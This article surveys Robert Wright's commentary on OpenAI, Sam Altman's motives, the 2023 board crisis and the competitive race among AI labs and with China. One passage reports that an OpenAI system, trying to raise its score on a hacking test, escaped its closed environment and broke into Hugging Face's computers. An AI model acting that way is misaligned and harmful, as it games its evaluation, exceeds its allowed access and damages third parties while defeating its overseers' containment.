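# Robert Wright's Nonzero commentary on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the incentives of frontier AI labs

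## Robert Wright, his newsletter and his first view of OpenAI

Robert Wright (born 1957) is an American journalist and author who publishes the Nonzero Newsletter and hosts the Nonzero podcast. Since early 2023 he has written regularly about artificial intelligence and the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. He writes often about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has described advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival while running a company that is working hard to build it. Wright wants to know why people in that position do not slow down, and why so many of them describe AI as a race that the United States must win against China.

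Wright came to the question as a generalist who had studied sociobiology at Princeton and worked as an editor at The New Republic and later at The Atlantic. He wrote books on evolutionary psychology (*The Moral Animal*, 1994), religion (*The Evolution of God*, 2009) and meditation (*Why Buddhism Is True*, 2017). In 2005 he and two partners launched Bloggingheads.tv, a site where pairs of writers argued by webcam. In *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, a profile for the business magazine Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) recalls watching Ezra Klein and Ta-Nehisi Coates on the site long before video podcasts became common.

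Wright's books most relevant to AI are *Nonzero* (1999), which gave the newsletter its name, and *The God Test*, published in June 2026. In *Nonzero* Wright argued that evolution, first biological and then cultural, tends towards greater complexity, and that complexity rewards cooperation. Scialabba (2026), reviewing *The God Test* in the magazine UnHerd, finds a similar argument there, applied to AI. The lawyer Alan Rozenshtein discussed the book with Wright on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, and the episode summary (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026) describes AI as an evolutionary threshold comparable to the whole history of life. According to the summary, people are failing to grasp the scale of the change, and meeting it will take new forms of international governance and a wider moral outlook.

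### Non-zero-sum situations and cognitive empathy

Wright applies two ideas to the AI companies that predate his interest in those companies. The first comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a non-zero-sum situation, both sides can gain or both can lose. For example, if the United States and China each hurried to build an AI system that neither could control, both would be worse off, whichever finished first.

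Wright thinks that such situations have become more common over the course of history, and that people have on the whole got better at handling them. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputed this when *Nonzero* appeared. He expected cooperation to grow only until the pleasure of having more than one's neighbours balanced the rewards of cooperating. The objection matters for AI because a country or company may care more about being ahead than about how well it does. Wright's point was that people who notice a shared interest have a better chance of acting on it, not that cooperation comes automatically.

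The second idea is cognitive empathy. In the Sinica Podcast's *Transcript* of a 2026 conversation with Wright, Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast on Chinese affairs, defines it as the discipline of working out what is going on in another person's mind, as distinct from sharing that person's feelings. Wright's example, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, a podcast interview from the same month, is the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Americans mostly explain the limits as self-defence, while many Chinese people believe the United States simply wants to keep China down. An American official who ignores that belief will misjudge how Beijing will respond.

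This kind of understanding does not require agreement. Wright made the same point about Iran, whose leaders saw American troops in neighbouring Iraq as a threat to their existence. He said that recognising this does not excuse Iran for encouraging militias to kill American soldiers, but that such understanding makes other people more predictable. Without it, two governments may miss a strong common interest because each mistakes the other's defensive moves for preparations for attack and responds in kind. Wright cites the military build-up before the First World War as the best-known case.

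### From Geoffrey Hinton to GPT-4

In 1983, as a young journalist researching an article about AI, Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who later helped found modern deep learning. Neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, had few supporters at the time. One of Hinton's colleagues had told Wright to see Hinton if he wanted to hear "the gospel".

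Wright told The Cognitive Revolution that he had missed the point, having assumed that a machine could handle language only if people first put the meanings of words into it by hand. The network he described in his 1984 article had a separate unit for each sense of a word, such as one for "throw" as in throwing a ball and another for "throw" as in throwing a party. Many researchers shared his assumption. The proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, written for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Developers of large language models instead train them to predict the next piece of text, and during that training the models form internal representations of what words mean, without anyone having to write the meanings down.

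After that, he followed the field only now and then. He wrote a cover story for Time when the Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and in 2010 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, changed his mind. Wright was under contract to write a book about cognitive empathy, and he gave the model an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. The model's answer was one word, "schadenfreude". Wright told Lichtenberg that he took this as a sign that the machine could take another person's perspective. One answer to one story is weak evidence for such a large claim, but this skill was the subject of his book, and he had thought of it as human.

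He soon published an essay titled "OK, it's time to freak out about AI". Some readers of the NonZero Newsletter found the headline unhelpful. Someone, apparently Wright, replied in the comments that to "freak out" meant to recognise the danger and start thinking about how to deal with it, and also welcomed one reader's suggestion of an AI that would teach cognitive empathy. But Wright has also called AI enthralling, and he credits a chatbot with spotting a missing "no" in a confusing scan report after his treatment for cancer.

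Wright thinks that AI is arriving faster than societies can adjust to it, that no one is in charge of it, and that no country can govern it alone. His view doesn't depend on AI threatening human extinction. At the end of May 2023, the heads of three frontier labs, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors objected that people who misuse AI would become dangerous well before any rogue machine did. In *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?*, Wright (2023) thought this was probably true but changed little, because many lesser harms could add up to a very large one. He compared the result to a storm that leaves no nation untouched, and thought that controlling it would require new national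 and international law.

In 2026 he added a political argument for going slowly. Too much change too fast makes a country disorderly, and an authoritarian takeover from within is most plausible during disorder. A headlong race with China could therefore bring about the kind of government that supporters of the race hope to keep out.

### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman asked the US government to regulate his industry. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies. The website Tech Policy Press published the exchange in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

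Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that it met safety standards, such as being unable to copy itself and escape its owner's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman told another senator that the easiest way to set the licensing threshold was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred to base it on a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create new biological agents, but said the list would be harder to draw up.

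Altman also said that national rules would not be enough, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to follow, because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies concerned. When Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no such scheme would work unless something was done about China, Altman replied that a full world organisation might not be necessary, as long as some set of controls had global effect.

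Three days later, in *Earthling*, the newsletter's news digest, Wright (2023) began with the senators' surprise at a chief executive who wanted tougher regulation, then went through the possible reasons. Some observers had a cynical explanation, that Altman wanted rules that would keep new competitors out. Wright added two others, without choosing among the three: Altman might care about humankind ("it's possible!"), or he might have sensed which way public opinion was moving. A Reuters/Ipsos poll released that week had found that 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, and Wright observed that a company in that position needs to change the story.

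The testimony contains evidence for and against the cynical reading. Altman told the senators more than once that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use) should have room to work. He also said he owned no shares in OpenAI. IBM, a much older and larger company, resisted the idea of a new agency, so being established was not enough to make a firm want one.

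None of this removes the suspicion. A rival that began small would come under the licensing scheme once its models were good enough to challenge the leaders, which is when the leaders would most want that rival delayed. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He said regulation could look serious but achieve little except to add costs that "only the big players" could bear. The fair conclusion in May 2023 was that Altman's proposal suited his company's interests and might also have been sincere, and Wright went no further than that.

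Wright was more interested in the call for international rules. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had already endorsed a treaty on AI, so the leaders of what Wright regarded as the two most advanced AI companies now both favoured some form of global governance. He thought the American right, which had opposed global governance for half a century, might also be open to it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70 percent of Donald Trump's supporters said that AI could threaten civilisation. Wright thought it unlikely but not impossible that they would come to support global governance. He also went further than Altman had, saying that guiding AI wisely would probably mean slowing it down.

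### The case for engagement with China

On 7 June 2023 Wright published a longer argument, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, which also ran in The Washington Post. It opens with Altman's words to the Senate and his blunter remark in January that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Wright (2023) argues that a licensing law is a poor match for such fears. He says the United States needs to change its foreign policy as deeply as it did after 1947, when the diplomat George Kennan made the case for "containing" the Soviet Union, but this time towards engagement with its rival.

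Wright's argument starts from harms he considered close to certain. *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (Wright, 2023), a summary of the Post version, lists waves of unemployment, stronger weapons for online partisans, better tools for criminal hackers, and new means for people who try to draw the vulnerable into "dark worlds". Because AI crosses borders, he argued, rules against such harms have to be international. They also need frequent revision as the technology changes, and enforcing them takes close and intrusive monitoring. Governments in a cold war do not readily let each other's inspectors in. Wright concluded that Washington should first try to reduce the tension with Beijing, and he asked whether AI, rather than the contest with China, should be the organising principle of American foreign policy.

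Altman and Wright both wanted something global, but Altman wanted to use American leverage over chips and companies to get it, and Wright thought this leverage was part of the problem. In May he had written that restricting China's supply of advanced chips would only guarantee that China learned to make its own, and would give Beijing less reason to worry about wrecking Taiwan's chip factories in an invasion.

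The weakest step is Wright's claim that better relations have to come first. He quoted Hinton in support, who hoped the two countries would see that they were "all in the same boat" and mentioned the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. But those governments made their agreements while they were still adversaries, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on one shared danger while quarrelling about the rest. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman hoped for something similar in a Foreign Affairs article that August. Wright praised the article but thought it too timid. The NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* argues that if AI governance must be "watertight everywhere", as Bremmer and Suleyman wrote, then a small zone of cooperation inside a general conflict would hardly be enough.

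Wright gave a fuller answer on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026. He said nuclear arms control was comparatively easy because AI requires a degree of openness that is much harder to achieve. His remedy is what he calls organic transparency, in which business people and scientists from two countries mix freely and each side learns a good deal about what the other is doing without a formal inspection. This is a reasonable explanation of why deep engagement would help. It is less clear that such contact would reveal what goes on inside a closely guarded data centre, and the plan depends on China's leaders wanting the same thing.

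Wright had doubts about the companies before Altman went to the Senate. In the 24 March issue of *Earthling*, Wright (2023) noted that slowing a technology is hard when several big firms are competing for dominance, and harder when any of them can point to a feared foreign power. An unnamed Microsoft executive had just told the journalist Sigal Samuel that the United States could not risk slowing down because it was in a "two-horse race" with China. Wright predicted that AI would give technology companies a reason to keep the public afraid, as arms manufacturers have long had.

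In May he did not turn that suspicion on Altman, although Altman had warned the senators that regulation might slow American industry and let China get ahead. Altman later emphasized that concern more. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was telling the Senate that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". In the meantime OpenAI's board had fired him and taken him back, and Wright would come to accuse him of opportunism. The kinder explanations of 2023 rested on the assumption that what a leader says about the dangers of AI helps predict what the company will do. If it doesn't, the companies' behavior needs another explanation.

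## The November 2023 board crisis and Sam Altman's motives

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired Altman. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, whose directors still had the final say over the company that sold ChatGPT. The main reason given in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which kept the directors from doing their job. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned. Within three days Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had offered Altman and Brockman their own research group. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, reported that most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to join them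 there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board, beside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman also made concessions. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, his side had first demanded that every director resign, but he returned without a board seat and still faced an investigation.

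### Wright's explanation

Commentators widely assumed that the directors thought Altman was reckless about safety. In *Sam Altman, aspiring savior*, published on 1 December, Wright (2023) acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong but said his argument did not depend on it. His argument concerned what he called the Sam Altman paradox, that Altman had long described advanced AI as a danger to the human species yet was working hard to make it "very advanced very soon".

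Wright was thinking of more than the contest between ChatGPT and its rivals. OpenAI let outside developers build and sell add-ons to its models, helped large companies adapt the models to their own needs, and had just introduced a tool that let anyone make a custom version of ChatGPT. Each new use makes AI more attractive to investors, whose money pays for more powerful models, which have more uses. Putting this in evolutionary terms, Wright thought it strange that someone who feared where a process was heading would speed up its rate of mutation.

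Wright doubted that the paradox could be explained by Altman faking his fears, because Altman had expressed them before he had an AI company to promote. In 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Wright based his own explanation on the same discussion, where Altman hoped that "regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" and added that the fate of the first superhuman machine intelligence would probably matter a great deal. Wright inferred that Altman thought the race could end well if a good guy won it, and that Altman, like most people, considered himself a good guy. On this reading, Altman could sincerely fear superintelligence and still hurry to build it, because he expected to be the one who would make it safe.

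Wright cited a 2019 post by Altman, which gave thirteen tips on how to succeed, as evidence of such confidence. The second tip was to have "almost too much self-belief", and Altman wrote that the most successful people he knew "believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion". Wright called this a non-clinical messiah complex and thought Altman might not object to the description.

Both posts are milder than they look in Wright's essay. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and the remark about good guys introduces that request. He wanted regulators to watch the companies' progress. He suggested that developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each step by which a program improved itself, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Groups that complied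 would get generous research funding. The "good guys" may therefore be the developers who follow the safety rules. Altman also wrote that a future in which the machine solves humanity's problems was "not the default case", so he was not assuming that all would be well if the right person won. But the post does contain the premise Wright most needed, that the first system could decide a great deal. Someone who believes that and, within the year, helps found a company to build such a system has probably concluded that he ought to be among the first.

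Wright also left out Altman's qualification, in *How to Be Successful*, that self-belief "must be balanced with self-awareness". In a longer passage that Lui quotes in *Sam Altman on self-belief and willfulness*, Altman tells readers to trust themselves more as they gather evidence that their judgment is good. This is sensible advice for someone starting companies, who can fail and try again, but it is a poor guide to a danger that might arrive only once, because a long run of business successes is little evidence that a person can control a superintelligence.

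Wright granted that Altman was probably a good guy, as humans go, but still thought the reasoning was bad. Many of AI's dangers, from job losses to bioweapons, do not depend on who wins, and they do more damage the faster they arrive. On superintelligence, Wright gave Altman credit for supporting international regulation and for reportedly spending a fair share of OpenAI's budget on alignment, research into keeping an AI's aims in line with human interests. But a person with so much self-belief may never ask what harm the sprint will have done if he turns out not to be the saviour. Because only a handful of companies had the most powerful models, Wright thought they might be able to agree on some basic norms of restraint, but he hadn't seen Altman push hard for any.

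The day before the firing, Altman told an audience that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back". The phrase comes from John Rawls, who used it for a thought experiment about justice in which you design a society that you will have to live in, without knowing what position you will hold in it. Wright ended the essay by suggesting that the heads of AI companies try this. Behind the veil, Altman could not count on being the famous head of OpenAI. He might be a tech support worker who had lost his job to one of its bots. The exercise is a good test of whether a decision-maker has considered the people who would lose out. It does not prove that AI should develop slowly, since a person behind the veil might also turn out to be a patient whom faster progress would have saved.

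*Sam Altman's Big, Bad Idea* (Wright, 2024) returned to the paradox the following February. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Altman was seeking investors for a plan to expand the world's production of chips and energy, and one source put the sum at five to seven trillion dollars. In an October 2023 interview, Altman had given his own reason for releasing AI widely. He said that society needed to confront the speed of the change, and that if billions of people used ChatGPT, they could think about what was coming and take part in the conversation. On this account, Altman could be sincere without seeing himself as a saviour. Wright answered that Silicon Valley had made similar promises about social media. Altman's argument also covers only part of what he was doing, since people can get used to today's models without anyone spending trillions of dollars to hasten the next ones.

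### Why the board acted

Within days of the firing, journalists had two theories about its cause, and Meyer mentioned both. One was that Altman had been secretly planning a chip venture. The other was a dispute over safety, in which Altman wanted to go faster and Sutskever wanted to go slower. Emmett Shear, who served briefly as interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. In *What Really Happened at OpenAI?*, a podcast from two days before the essay, Wright and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee (2023) discussed whether the press had exaggerated the split between safety and speed, and tried out a cynical psychological reading of the crisis.

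The safety theory persisted. By 2024 it had become an internet catchphrase, "What did Ilya see?", which implied that Sutskever had seen something alarming at OpenAI. In November of that year Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Wright that people in the field increasingly accepted a version of the theory. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Labenz says that OpenAI had made a breakthrough in getting models to reason, and that Sutskever decided powerful AI was now close and Altman was the wrong person to lead the company. OpenAI then spent about a year testing the work and turning it into a product, the reasoning model o1. Wright was surprised, because he had taken the catchphrase for sheer conjecture and had heard a quite different story. Labenz warned that his details could be wrong. He also mentioned old emails, made public through court filings,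 in which OpenAI's founders already seemed not to trust one another much.

Reuters reported that staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity, but Platformer reported that the board never received such a letter.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted within their powers, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, the new chair, described a "significant breakdown in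 trust" that extended to Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale worked for a committee of the board that had replaced most of Altman's critics, and OpenAI released only a summary, so the firm's judgment of Altman's conduct calls for some caution. Its account of the directors' reasons is more reliable because it matches their own. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted Toner as saying that after years of such behaviour the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In October 2023 she and colleagues had published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

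If Toner is right, the crisis was also a struggle for control. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and Platformer reported that the remaining six could not agree on replacements. With only six directors, one more departure could decide who oversaw the chief executive.

Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since started a rival company, accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to give $38 million to a non-profit that they later turned into a business. RTÉ reported that OpenAI said Musk had known of the for-profit plan and wanted control for himself. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to attack Altman's honesty, but their evidence came largely from people who had worked with Altman.

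Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. These dates are hard to reconcile with the theory that Labenz described, because a breakthrough in late 2023 might have made Sutskever act sooner but cannot have caused a complaint that was already a year old. Safety was still part of his thinking. The radio station 97.9 WEVE reported his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

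Mira Murati, the former technology chief who ran OpenAI for a weekend after the firing, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She accused him of "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, with "no one single cause". According to Fortune (2026), she said the pattern included his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" and called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

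The dispute over candour is the best-supported explanation, and it includes much of the other two. The directors were responsible for keeping a dangerous technology safe and relied on their chief executive to tell them what the company was doing, so doubting his word was a safety problem even if no particular model had alarmed them.

### Self-belief or opportunism

Most of this testimony concerns how Altman treated his colleagues, not what he believes about AI, which is the subject of Wright's theory. A person might well deceive directors who stood in his way because he sincerely believed that humanity's future depended on his winning, or merely because he wanted to keep his position.

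In a message from the company's early years, shown as an exhibit at the trial, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not trusted his judgments during a negotiation. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman said in court that he had been considering a run for governor of California, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lawyer also pressed him about deals between OpenAI and companies he had invested in. Altman said that he had fully disclosed these conflicts and had stayed out of the decisions where appropriate. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, but he could still gain from its business through his other investments.

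The New Yorker had published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, a month before he testified. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also drew on internal memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, whom Altman had singled out for thanks in his 2015 post. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a job on which humanity's future might depend. Sutskever and Amodei later founded their own AI companies, which gives them an interest in Altman's reputation, but they compiled the memos while they worked at OpenAI. Altman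 called the article "incendiary" in a blog post. The Decoder reported that in the same post he admitted past mistakes and compared the struggle for power in the AI industry to the "Ring of Power", which in Tolkien's novels corrupts even those who mean to use it well.

The record does not show whether self-belief or opportunism drives Altman. The 2015 post is good evidence that he feared superintelligence before he had much to gain by saying so, and the later testimony does not contradict it. The case for opportunism is strongest where his public positions changed with his company's interests, as Wright (2025) argued about Altman's statements on China in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*. The later evidence most weakens the idea that AI will be safe if a good guy wins the race. Several people who knew Altman well decided they could not rely on his word, and if they were right, the plan was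 unsafe even if he believed in it.

Wright wondered why the New Yorker article and a Wall Street Journal article on Altman's financial conflicts had appeared so close together, when the outlines of both stories had long been public. In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) guessed that the cause was OpenAI's loss of ground to Anthropic over the previous six months. Investors and employees worried about their shares would be more willing to criticise Altman to reporters, and the Journal had found growing talk of replacing him. Wright called this speculation that "could well be wrong". Farrow's timetable weakens the guess somewhat, because he had started work a year and a half earlier, well before OpenAI's bad six months. Musk's lawsuit may explain the timing just as well, since it was making internal documents public. But Wright noted that the timing would fit the unflattering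 view that Silicon Valley forgives a lack of integrity in chief executives who make money.

### The attack on Altman's house

At about four in the morning on Friday 10 April 2026, a few days after the New Yorker article appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set a gate alight and hurt no one. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder. The authorities alleged that he had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had written of "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reported that the authorities attributed the attack to hatred of AI. A second attack, with gunfire, followed within three days of the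 first.

Altman suggested a link between the firebomb and the "incendiary" article. He published a photograph of his family, hoping to dissuade the next attacker, and Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that "words have power too". Others blamed people who warn of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the ideas of the "Doomers" had consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the logical outcome of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both men's arguments also apply to Altman, because he gave a nearly as stark warning in 2015.

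Wright thought that writers bear no moral responsibility for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. He did think it fair to ask which kinds of speech make violence more likely. He wrote that anyone assigning blame should assign some to Silicon Valley, where rich people with a stake in AI were keeping serious discussion of regulation from having any effect. He cited Brockman's $50 million donation to a super PAC (a political committee with no spending limit) that fights AI regulation. Wright saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments had influenced the attacker more than the perception that powerful people were denying such arguments a fair hearing.

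The court documents link the accused man to the fear of extinction, and Wright offers no evidence that lobbying had angered him. Wright's argument better explains the wider hostility towards AI companies. He quotes the journalist Casey Newton as saying that people are furious because a small group with elite money is building AI very quickly, and the average person has no meaningful control over it.

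Wright's main example was an episode of All-In, a podcast popular with technology investors. On it, the investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and took the decision as a sign that AI companies need little regulation. The host disclosed that Gerstner's firm has stakes worth billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI. Wright drew the opposite conclusion. The head of the next company to build such a model would face the same choice, with a lot of revenue at stake and a bitter rival close behind, and Wright was not confident that either Altman or Amodei would show enough restraint.

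## Why labs that fear AI still race to build it

Wright's doubts about Altman and Amodei were based on their competitive incentives as well as their characters. A company with a strong rival has reason to hurry even if its chief executive doesn't want to be a saviour. A chief executive who also fears that a hostile government will build advanced AI first has even more reason to hurry.

### Competition between companies

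Suppose two labs, A and B, have each built a model that criminals could use to break into computers. Each lab can release its model now or wait a few months while software companies fix the weaknesses. The numbers in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better for the company, and A's result comes first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

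If lab B waits, lab A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting, because an early release wins customers from B. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the real labs.

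Now suppose the government imposes a 2-point fine on any lab that releases early. Each lab then does better to wait, whatever the other does. But if the fine applies only to A, then A waits, B releases, and A gets 1 point, which is less than it got without any rule. A company in this position can sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still refuse to slow down alone.

The table leaves out the public, who would suffer much of the harm but have no part in the decision. It also assumes that executives care only about how their company does. An executive who cared enough about the harm would wait even if that hurt the company, so character still matters, but competition increases how much the company loses by waiting.

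In May 2025, Wright discussed what was "really driving the AI arms race(s)" with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, in *OpenAI and the AI Arms Race* (Wright, 2025). The plural fits because a lab can race against its neighbours in San Francisco and against China at the same time. In April 2026, in *Dario, Demis, Sam* (Wright, 2026), he and Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer went through the founding doctrines of the leading labs, then discussed "how market forces overwhelm good intentions". OpenAI, a non-profit that grew into one of the industry's largest businesses, is the obvious example. Quartz reported that Amodei has himself described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

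But Amodei (2026) disputes that competition pushes companies only towards recklessness. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the table's terms, a good reputation adds points for waiting. This probably works best for practices that cost little compared with months of lost sales. Amodei also concedes that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

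### What happened after Mythos

Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in April 2026, put a real company in a similar position. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and shared the model with Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, Google and others so they could fix their software.

Brad Gerstner, the investor who praised the decision on All-In, also said it served Anthropic's long-term interest. Wright noticed that Gerstner still wanted the company to get "a ton of credit", which people do not usually give for pursuing self-interest. Wright suggested that Gerstner may have meant that a company in a fierce race finds it hard to act on its long-term interest. If so, Wright agreed with him and thought the point supported his own case for regulation.

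Anthropic's choice was easier than the one in the table. OpenAI was only rumoured to be close to a model of the same strength, so Anthropic risked less by waiting than it would have if an equal model had already been on sale. It could also compromise by letting selected companies use the model. The episode therefore shows that a lab can hold back when it is ahead, but it is weaker evidence of what a lab would do when it is level with its rival or behind.

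The restraint lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, according to The Decoder, shortly after filing a draft for a stock market listing. There is no evidence that the listing hastened the release, and the delay had given software companies some time to fix their products. The US government soon intervened, so within three months of Gerstner's praise the companies no longer decided alone whether to release their models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. In a conversation with Wright recorded during this dispute, Rozenshtein said the government was worried that China or someone else would misuse Fable.

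In July, an OpenAI system trying to improve its score on a test of its hacking skills escaped its closed environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Neither Gerstner's argument nor Wright's reply had covered this kind of danger, because both were about when a company should release a finished model, and this harm occurred during testing. Anthropic's April lead lasted five months at most, because by September OpenAI had released Astra, which helped put OpenAI at the front of the race, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

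### Amodei's case for getting ahead

Amodei would have a reason to hurry even if every American rival disappeared. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that democracies should be the first to build powerful AI, which he described as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and then bargain from strength. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he asked people to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel prizewinner in any field. Such a country would speed up science and the economy, and it could also direct swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

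Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about races. If the United States and China were evenly matched, both would keep pushing AI forward because it has so much economic and military value. He thought critics of AI laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. His solution was to build a lead and use part of it for safety work. A country two years ahead could take six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead.

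A country can widen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster leaves less time for care, so Amodei put more hope in export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He still expected to need some extra speed, and he granted that the plan might be futile.

Amodei also said he would accept a domestic law but doubted that a treaty would work. An American law binds OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic alike, as the fine in the table would, but no higher government could enforce a treaty between the United States and China. He thought that cooperation with Beijing was worth trying and that agreements might make things 10 percent safer, but he expected the two countries to race by default. Only compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change that, and he told people who wanted a pause that their "number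 one task" was to produce it.

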